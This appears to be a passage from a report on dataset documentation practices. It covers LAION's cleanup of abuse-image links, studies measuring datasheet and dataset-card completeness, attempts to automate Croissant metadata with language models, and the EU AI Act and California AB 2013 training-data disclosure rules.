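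The repair took eight months. In its announcement of the new version, LAION (2024) says it worked with child protection organisations in Britain and Canada, which keep lists of checksums for known abuse images. LAION had already computed checksums for its own images in March 2023 to detect whether anyone had swapped the picture behind a link, so it could compare the lists without opening any images. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Stanford's experts had confirmed.

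The result, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion links, and the original remains withdrawn. People have to state their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading the new version. One edition also leaves out about 65 million links that a classifier rated very likely unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious words. A stricter edition leaves out 176 million to remove most pornography.

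LAION also dealt with old copies of its dataset, which the creators of the face datasets had not done. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new release and delete every link that is missing from the new one. Publishing a list of the abuse links would have told people where to find the material, but the comparison hides them among tens of millions of harmless links. Owners of old copies must choose to use this method, and it doesn't change models trained on the old dataset.

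LAION overstates its finding when it calls 2,236 an upper limit on the number of links to suspected abuse material in the original LAION-5B and says that this refutes claims of many thousands. The number is a limit only for images already on its partners' lists, and LAION's checksums match only exact copies of a file, so they would miss a resized copy of a known image. Some of the other deleted links may have led to such images, but nobody has counted them. In the documentation of Re-LAION-5B, LAION can accurately state that it removed every link that matched its partners' lists as of July 2024, but it can't promise that no abuse material remains.

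## Whether documentation gets written and what it changes

Several research teams have measured how much of the information in these forms is published by dataset makers. Their results seem to conflict because the teams counted different things. There is much less evidence on whether the information changes anyone's decisions.

### How much dataset makers publish

In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) searched 602 dataset papers for 30 pieces of information: ten basic Croissant fields, such as name and licence, and the 20 responsible AI fields. On average, a paper covered 19.2 of the 30. More than 99% gave a name, a description and a creator, but fewer than a quarter gave collection dates or explained how the makers handled missing data.

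A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, filled in the fields for all 602 of these papers. At least three annotators then rated each of its answers for 102 of them, but nobody reviewed the other 500.

| Information in the paper | 102 checked papers | 500 unchecked papers |
|---|---|---|
| How the makers collected the data | 100% | 99% |
| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Analysis of annotation quality | 67% | 43% |
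| Number of labels per item | 57% | 41% |
| Maintenance plan | 51% | 35% |
| Annotators' demographics | 43% | 30% |
| Dates of collection | 26% | 21% |
| Handling of missing data | 13% | 5% |

The 102 checked papers cover 21.7 fields on average and the unchecked ones 18.7. The team chose the checked papers by hand and they may be better documented, so the gap doesn't show how many fields the model missed. Some of the gap comes from differences in how people and the model filled in the form. Almost a third of it comes from the field for whether a dataset still receives updates, which has an answer for every checked paper but only 8% of the others. This is probably because people entered "no" when a paper didn't mention updates, while the model left the field blank.

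Arda and colleagues counted only what the papers contain and found a licence in about a fifth of them, but dataset creators often put the licence on the download page. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) looked at those pages for 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four hosting sites, and found licence terms on 79%. They checked for 39 items, and very few pages had more than half of those that applied. Only 19% gave the dates of collection, 2% named uses to avoid, and none explained what happens to old versions. Every score is lower because the list includes items that hardly anyone publishes, such as a probabilistic model of the data.

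The two studies' results differ most on whether the makers described how they collected the data. Nearly all the papers include this description, but only 53% of the download pages do. Someone who downloads a dataset without reading the paper may therefore miss information that the makers wrote down.

What gets documented also depends on the hosting site. Nearly all the pages on Hugging Face and the UCI repository listed papers or systems that use the dataset, while none on Kaggle or OpenML did. Rondina and colleagues conclude that information tends to appear where a site's form has a field for it. But a site may fill in some of these fields itself, so a completed field doesn't always reflect effort by the dataset's makers.

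Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a description page, or "dataset card", with any text on it, but those datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had text under all five headings of the site's template, compared with 7.9% of those with cards but no downloads.

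The 86.0% counts a heading as filled in if there is any text under it, so it may be compatible with Rondina and colleagues' finding that only two of 25 popular Hugging Face datasets named any uses to avoid. In the top 100 cards, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up 2.1% of the text. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), which presents a system for generating such cards, found a similar imbalance, with thorough technical details but little on privacy, legal matters or limitations.

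None of these counts measures the quality of the answers. A University of Toronto team tried to judge it with a rubric based on archival and library standards. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024), three raters evaluated 25 datasets on 19 elements, mainly to test the rubric. The datasets came from a special track for them at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and six had no datasheet or similar document. The share of ratings on which the raters disagreed fell from 32% in the training round to 7% in the last, partly because the last round added a step in which they read one another's evaluations and could revise their own.

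The team then scored 30 more datasets on a revised list of 18 elements for *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024). The best dataset met the minimum standard on 86% of the elements and the worst on 39%. All 30 passed on explaining their purpose, but none passed on stating the authors' standpoint or measuring the dataset's environmental footprint. A dataset that fails those two elements can score at most 89%, only slightly above the best dataset's 86%. The scores are less alarming if those two elements are considered optional.

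| Study | Where the team looked | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arda and colleagues | 602 papers | Any information in the paper, mostly as found by a model | 64% of fields on average |
| Rondina and colleagues | 100 download pages | Yes or no for each of 39 items | Very few pages above 50% |
| Yang and colleagues | 7,433 dataset cards | Any text under each of five headings | All five filled in on 86.0% of the top 100 |
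| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Documentation of 30 NeurIPS datasets | Two reviewers' judgement against a minimum standard | 39% to 86% of elements |

### What conference requirements have achieved

NeurIPS opened its datasets track in 2021 and has since added requirements, which Winata, Anugraha and colleagues trace in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025). At first, authors had to supply a link to the data and a licence, and the organisers encouraged them to use a form such as the datasheet. The track later added rules on machine-readable descriptions, and in 2025 it made Croissant the required format. The organisers wanted to standardise submissions and make datasets easier to compare and assess, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025).

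The early requirements did not visibly raise the Toronto team's scores. The median dataset met 78% of the minimum standards in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023. The share with a datasheet or similar document fell from 80% to 50%. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the study covered only ten datasets from each year and a fall from eight to five could easily be chance.

The conference looks better when compared with journals. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) examined 232 dataset papers from the same NeurIPS track and a sample from journals that publish scientific data. Limits on how far the data generalises were mentioned in 65% of the NeurIPS papers, compared with 8% of the journal papers, and social concerns in 58%, compared with 12%. The requirements may have contributed to this difference, but NeurIPS authors also write for people who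 will train models on the data, and many of the scientists may not have had such readers in mind.

An author could comply with the 2025 Croissant rule without writing anything new because, as *Croissant Baker* notes, hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate a basic file once someone uploads the data.

Arda and colleagues report that the 2026 rule also requires every dataset submission to include the responsible AI fields, most of which software can't fill in by inspecting the data. They cite a survey in which 16% of the 2025 authors reported difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting the data and generating the Croissant file. In its own review of that year's track, NeurIPS mentions problems with very large datasets.

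To tell whether the rule works, someone has to read the entries in the new files, not just count the files, because an author can satisfy the rule with "standard cleaning" or "none known". A fair test would compare the entries with dataset papers at similar conferences, before and after the rule took effect. Winata and colleagues note that two of those conferences, ICML and ICLR, had no such requirement in 2025.

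### Why the gaps persist

*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 14 people who worked with data at one large technology company. Between two interviews in the summer of 2020, the researchers asked each participant to answer the datasheet's questions, on a 15-page form, about a dataset they had recently used.

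Participants thought documentation was useful but saw little reason to spend time on it. "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one told the researchers. The maker of a dataset has to do the work of documenting it now, while most of the benefit goes to other people later. One team had a model whose training data came with no record of its origin, which one member said made the data useless. The team then started keeping its own short provenance files.

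Participants also had trouble imagining a reader. They judged the questions by whether they needed the answers themselves, and didn't explain terms that only their own team would know. Most answered only the first part of each question, although the form also asked for a description. Five answered some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for. Some regarded code as the best documentation. The forum company's cleaning script would show that the company deleted comments of under four words, but not why it did so or which kinds of abuse the dataset lost as a result.

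Some knowledge about a dataset is lost before anyone starts documenting it. One participant described trying to learn as much as possible from a colleague who was about to retire. Others relied on slides, emails and newsletters that their teams had written for other purposes. If the person who chose a filter has left, there may be nobody who can answer a question about it, however good the documentation form is.

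The study covers four teams at one company. Ten of the 14 participants chose datasets that changed continuously, which the datasheet was not designed for. Participants also saw the full list of questions only after their datasets existed. Heger and colleagues therefore warn against treating the study as an evaluation of datasheets. It explains how people can value documentation and still not write it, but it does not measure how often each obstacle occurs.

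Later work suggests that dataset makers outside company teams face obstacles too. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* found that the origin of published datasets is often unclear because their makers describe filtering and selection ambiguously. It also found that few of the sites hosting these datasets offer both structured descriptions and version control, so even makers who want to document their data may have no suitable place to do it.

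### Noticing a problem and acting on it

The most direct evidence that datasheets affect their readers is an experiment by Karen Boyd, which Heger and colleagues summarise. Boyd gave data scientists and machine learning engineers a dataset to use in an imaginary project and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Those who also received a datasheet mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others.

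Boyd wrote the datasheet for the study, so the result shows the effect of a datasheet written by a researcher. A typical dataset card, with a line or two on limitations, would probably have less effect. The study also measured what people mentioned, and an engineer who notices a problem still has to consider it serious, know of an alternative, and have the time and authority to change the plan.

Documentation does not always change what people do. Fairness researchers kept using the unreliable "sex" column of the German Credit dataset even though documentation existed, but they may never have read it. One participant in Heger and colleagues' study complained that coworkers glance at the team's documentation and then arrange a meeting to ask questions that it answers.

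Datasheets do contain material that engineers could act on. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, analysed ten datasheets and ten model cards, which are similar documents for models. They found many statements that could become system requirements, though the level of detail varied. They deliberately looked for good examples, and they did not study whether any team had used the information this way.

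A stronger experiment would measure what people do. Researchers could ask several teams to build a filter for the video-game forum from the gardening dataset, and give only half of them the datasheet. They could then count how many teams in each group label some of the new forum's comments before relying on the old labels. If the teams with the datasheet mention the difference between the forums more often but are no more likely to label new comments, the datasheet has raised awareness but not improved the filter.

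### Whether software should write the answers

Heger and colleagues found some support for Gebru and colleagues' view that people should write datasheets by hand because answering the questions makes them reflect. Several participants said the form had made them think, one of them about other datasets as well. But most did not connect the questions with possible harms until the interviewer prompted them, and many wanted software to fill in as much of the form as possible. The researchers did not simply make that a design goal, because full automation would take away the chance to reflect.

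Supporters of automation point to the number of datasets. Arda and colleagues report that Hugging Face has over 500,000 public datasets and that people added more than 32,000 a month in 2025, and conclude that writing descriptions by hand cannot keep up. *Croissant Baker* cites an estimate of 15 to 30 minutes for writing a Croissant file manually. At half an hour each, describing 32,000 datasets would take 16,000 hours a month, but that work would be spread among the datasets' makers. The responsible AI fields would add to each maker's share. The argument for automation is therefore stronger for old datasets whose makers have moved on, and for anyone who has to review thousands of descriptions.

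The case for automation also depends on the type of information. Software can read file sizes, column names and data types directly from the files, and people learn little by entering them manually. On 25 datasets from the 2025 NeurIPS track, *Croissant Baker*'s tool matched the submitted descriptions on 97.9% of the data types it compared. A person still has to supply or review descriptions of purpose and meaning.

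Some information falls between these two kinds because the makers have put it in a paper but not in the dataset's description. *CroissantMiner* tests whether models can transfer it from the paper to the description. Arda and colleagues ran 24 systems on 88 of the checked papers and scored them from 0 to 1. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper in one pass, scored 0.71. Dividing the work among several steps or agents made the results worse. The most difficult fields were those with long answers, such as how the makers cleaned the data, where the information may be scattered across several sections. Human annotators also agreed least on these fields, so some of the difficulty comes from vague field definitions.

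These models are from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably score higher. But even a better model could not extract information that is missing from a paper, and the checked papers gave no information for 35.6% of the responsible AI fields. A model should leave those fields blank, because a plausible guess would hide the gap.

Many people propose a compromise in which a model drafts the documentation and the dataset's maker corrects it. Arda and colleagues offer their own system for this, and one of their checks suggests a risk. Their annotators had created the reference answers by reviewing drafts from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and for ten papers the team repeated the process with drafts from GPT-5.4.

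| Model | Score when annotators had reviewed Sonnet 4.5's drafts | Score when annotators had reviewed GPT-5.4's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Each model scored far higher when judged against answers that had begun as its own drafts, even though people had checked every answer. Some of this advantage is harmless, since two correct summaries can include different details. But it also suggests that reviewers tend to keep a draft's content and overlook omissions, which are easy to miss when the rest of the answer reads well. Among the answers that annotators criticised in the main study, 43.0% of the faults were missing information and only 9.7% were invented information.

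The forum company could preserve some of the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted by writing its own answers about purpose, known faults and uses to avoid before it sees a draft. Software could fill in the technical fields, and a model could then compare the answers with the company's notes and list what is missing. Somebody would still have to think about how to answer a prompt such as "the notes don't include a reason for removing short comments".

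### Scores for datasets

Winata and colleagues object that even a complete datasheet only describes a dataset and gives reviewers no scale for comparing it with others. Conference checklists mostly accept "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and these answers can't easily describe a dataset that people labelled with help from a language model. Authors can also give vague answers, and reviewers often lack the time or expertise to question them.

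Winata and colleagues' alternative, DataRubrics, rates a dataset on ten dimensions, including its sources, annotators, quality checks and originality. People or language models can apply the criteria, and the ratings are meant to guide expert reviewers, not replace them. They had people rate 100 NeurIPS papers and used models to rate papers from several other conferences.

A scale would at least distinguish an answer of "none known" from an error count based on 200 checked labels, whereas counting completed fields scores both the same. It might also save reviewers time. The Toronto team needed about an hour per dataset with its rubric. At that rate, rating each of the 987 submissions to the NeurIPS track in 2023 just once would have taken nearly 1,000 hours.

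Consistent ratings are hard to achieve, however. In one of the Toronto team's early rounds, three raters read the same discussion of a dataset's possible harms and gave it full, partial and no credit. Using a model as the rater does not obviously solve this. The model that judged long answers for *CroissantMiner* matched the human consensus 71.5% of the time on a sample with a larger share of difficult cases, about as often as two people matched each other. It was more lenient than the people in 45 of the 57 cases where they disagreed. This leniency is a particular problem if authors learn to write what the model rates highly.

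A documentation score based on a paper measures how the makers describe their data, and that description may be wrong. Rating RVL-CDIP's documentation could not have established that 10.5% of its labels were wrong, because nobody had checked them all. A reviewer who has the data and clear category definitions can test the description by relabelling a small random sample. With an error rate of 10.5%, a sample of 50 would contain at least one wrong label more than 99% of the time.

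## Laws that require disclosure of training data

Laws in the European Union and California now require companies to publish information about their training data. Both focus on where the data came from, and neither requires companies to publish how their annotators chose labels. Another EU rule covers labelling, but the EU has postponed it until at least December 2027.

| Rule | Who must comply | Who sees the information | Position in December 2026 |
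|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | The public | In force, with fines possible since August |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Authorities and official assessors | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | The public | In force since January, with a court challenge under way |

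### The EU's public summary

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires their providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty has applied to new models, including those released under open-source licences, since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

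The level of detail required depends on the source. Providers must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public data of that type, such as text or images. For websites they crawled themselves, they must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. For data licensed from rights holders, providers have to disclose only that they have licences and what types of content these cover. They give the total amount of data as one of three ranges. The highest range for text is over 10 trillion tokens.

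Datasets labelled by people the provider hired belong under "Other sources of data", where the provider gives a narrative description. The form has no specific questions about the labels or the people who made them.

The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether the provider used a particular book or picture. Providers must also keep a more detailed technical file, which includes how they obtained and selected their data. The AI Office can request this file, but the public can't see it.

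### The postponed rules for high-risk systems

Article 10 of the AI Act covers systems classed as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must manage the design choices behind the data, its origin, its labelling and cleaning, and the assumptions about what it measures. The technical documentation must describe the labelling procedures, in a part the Act calls "datasheets".

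These requirements come much closer to treating a dataset as a process than the public summary does. But the documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that assess some products before sale. A job applicant rejected by such a system has no right under these articles to read how annotators labelled its training data.

The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the amendment, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

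The amendment also affects demographic labels, which researchers need to detect unequal error rates. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a, as published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends this permission to providers of other AI systems and to organisations that use them. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

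### AB 2013 and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems or services that are publicly available to Californians to post documentation on their websites, including a "high-level summary" of the training datasets. The Act covers systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems.

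The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, the purpose of any cleaning, the dates of collection and the use of synthetic data. For labelled datasets, developers must also describe the types of labels. This is the only item in either public law specifically about categories, and a bare list such as "abusive, acceptable" might satisfy it.

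Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025, three days before the state's training data law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also argued that forcing it to disclose information violated its right to free speech. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, without ruling that it is constitutional. He found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

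The company appealed, and in May it told the appeals court that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). In July, several groups filed briefs supporting the law. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a supporter of the law, expected a decision later in the year (CAIDP, 2026, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*). Meanwhile, xAI has published EU summaries for at least two of its models.

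### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and is dated the day before the model's release in the EU.

| Question | What OpenAI discloses | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which public datasets? | Common Crawl, and general types of others | Which Common Crawl snapshots |
| Which websites did it crawl? | Types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources | Any domain name |
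| Which private data? | "Partnerships" with third parties | The partners and what they supplied |
| Which data came from users? | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | How much |
| Which models wrote data? | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | The exact versions, prompts and amounts |
| How did it select data? | Filters for quality, safety, duplicates, personal information and piracy | The rules, thresholds and amounts removed |
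| Which label categories? | Nothing | Everything |
| Who were the annotators? | OpenAI, its vendors and "experienced professionals" | Their number, pay, instructions and agreement |

The sources get the most space, but a website owner still can't find out whether OpenAI used their pages, because the form asks for a list of domain names and OpenAI gives only kinds of site. The Commission's wording may partly justify this, since the notice also describes the list as having a "summarised narrative form". OpenAI says its crawling began in about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, and doesn't explain how that was possible.

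OpenAI uses two sentences to describe all the data that people made for the model. It states that it and its vendors create data to improve the model on many tasks, and it gives professional work as an example. It does not mention preference labels, although it has used them since before ChatGPT.

OpenAI also applies the summary to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". A later release may be trained on data that did not exist in September. The Commission requires providers to update a summary every six months if further training has changed its content, or sooner if the change is significant.

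### Grades for 64 summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, is the main systematic study of these documents. It divides the form into 242 checks. An evaluator scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and gives more weight to the important ones. The checks produce one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it).

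In January 2026 the team found only four published summaries, along with a similar document from Microsoft. It found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, it had found 39. The AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 by early December. Another 46 models appeared to need a summary, but the Lab could not find one for any of them. The threat of fines probably explains much of the increase, although companies also released new models during the year.

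The AI Accountability Lab has graded 64 of the 80 summaries. Eleven received an A or B for usefulness, 26 received a C, and 27 received a D or F. The A and B summaries came from smaller or publicly minded projects, such as the Swiss AI Initiative, and from a few companies, including Adobe. The summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, as did OpenAI's five other graded summaries. In August, the Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled.

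A low grade does not prove that a provider broke the law, because the Lab counts optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that disclose more. One person scored each of the first five summaries and another checked the scores, so the lack of recorded disagreement does not show that independent readers would give the same grades. A high grade may also reflect how little a provider was required to disclose. Bria AI scored 95% for usefulness, but it trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, about which the form asks very little.

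The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These may matter more than reading the forms, since an outsider can rarely tell whether an entry is true. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model may have memorised a text without ever reproducing it, and that questioning the model cannot reveal what the annotators earned.

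### Trade secrets, security and cost

Rights holders need to know whether a company used their work before they can object, ask for payment or sue. A summary that mentions "community sites" doesn't help them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the Lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. Researchers need different details, such as the share of each language or source, to judge what a model is likely to do badly. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for rejecting the group's proposal for exact figures on size and composition in favour of broad ranges.

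Developers argue that their choice of data is part of what they sell. In its complaint, xAI describes its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". The Center for AI and Digital Policy objects that much of this material came from other people. But a selection can be a trade secret even if every item in it is public. The case for secrecy is strongest for the proportions of the data mix and the filtering rules, which the EU form deliberately leaves out.

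The case for secrecy is weaker for the items that would help rights holders most. A list of domain names without amounts reveals which sites a company used but not how much it relied on each, though the list could still alert a competitor to a good source it had overlooked. Naming the Common Crawl snapshots would reveal even less, since anyone can download them. A website owner could then check whether a page was in the snapshot, but not whether it survived the company's filters.

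The security argument against disclosure is that a list of sources would show an attacker where to plant false or harmful text. This concern is more serious for obscure sites that a company crawls repeatedly than for large sites, which an attacker could guess without the list. If the list is published after training, an attacker can't use it to corrupt the model it describes, but could use it to target the next one.

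The cost of disclosure depends on what records the company kept. Software can easily count the domain names in a crawler's log, but reconstructing the origin of old files may be impossible. The Commission therefore lets providers of models released before August 2025 leave gaps in their disclosures if they explain why. Checking the rights to every work would be far more expensive, but neither public law requires it.

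As a compromise, developers could let people submit a document and learn whether it was in the training data, without publishing the whole list. Shen and colleagues call this membership access. It would keep most of the data mix confidential, but the developer would have to decide how much overlap counts as a match, since a news story may appear on hundreds of sites. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that providers answer such requests about domains.

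### Why these laws reveal little about labels

Both public laws respond largely to concerns about copyright and personal data, which lead to questions about the sources of the texts and pictures a company took. Labelling rules, such as whether two out of three annotators had to agree, don't affect copyright.

If the gardening forum had to complete the EU form for its 10,000 comments, it would select text as the data type, choose the smallest size range, name its own forum as the source and add that people it hired had labelled the comments. For California, it would also list the two labels, "abusive" and "acceptable". Even if every answer were true and complete, a reader would not know the voting rule, which determines whether 6%, 11% or 20% of the test comments count as abusive.

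The form also leaves out two steps that shape labels. Its section on synthetic data excludes the use of a model to "clean or enrich" data, for example by writing descriptions of images. Those descriptions act as labels when a developer trains an image generator on them, but that section doesn't require the developer to list the model that wrote them. The form's section on removing illegal content also excludes selection meant to make a model more capable.

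Grades based on the form have the same gap. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), an assessment of an earlier OpenAI summary, gave the part on synthetic and other data 93% for transparency. Human labelling belongs in that part, but all three faults the Lab listed there concern the models that generated synthetic data.

Shen and colleagues list the kinds of information that a law could require, and note which laws already do. They name no law that requires several of these, including the vendors who collected or labelled the data, the contracts with data providers, and who the workers were and how they were paid. The EU could add questions about these to its form, and also ask how many labels each example received and what rule was used to combine them. Most of the answers would reveal little about a company's sources. Requiring the full instructions to annotators would be harder,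 because they help determine how a chatbot behaves, and a developer could reasonably claim them as a trade secret.
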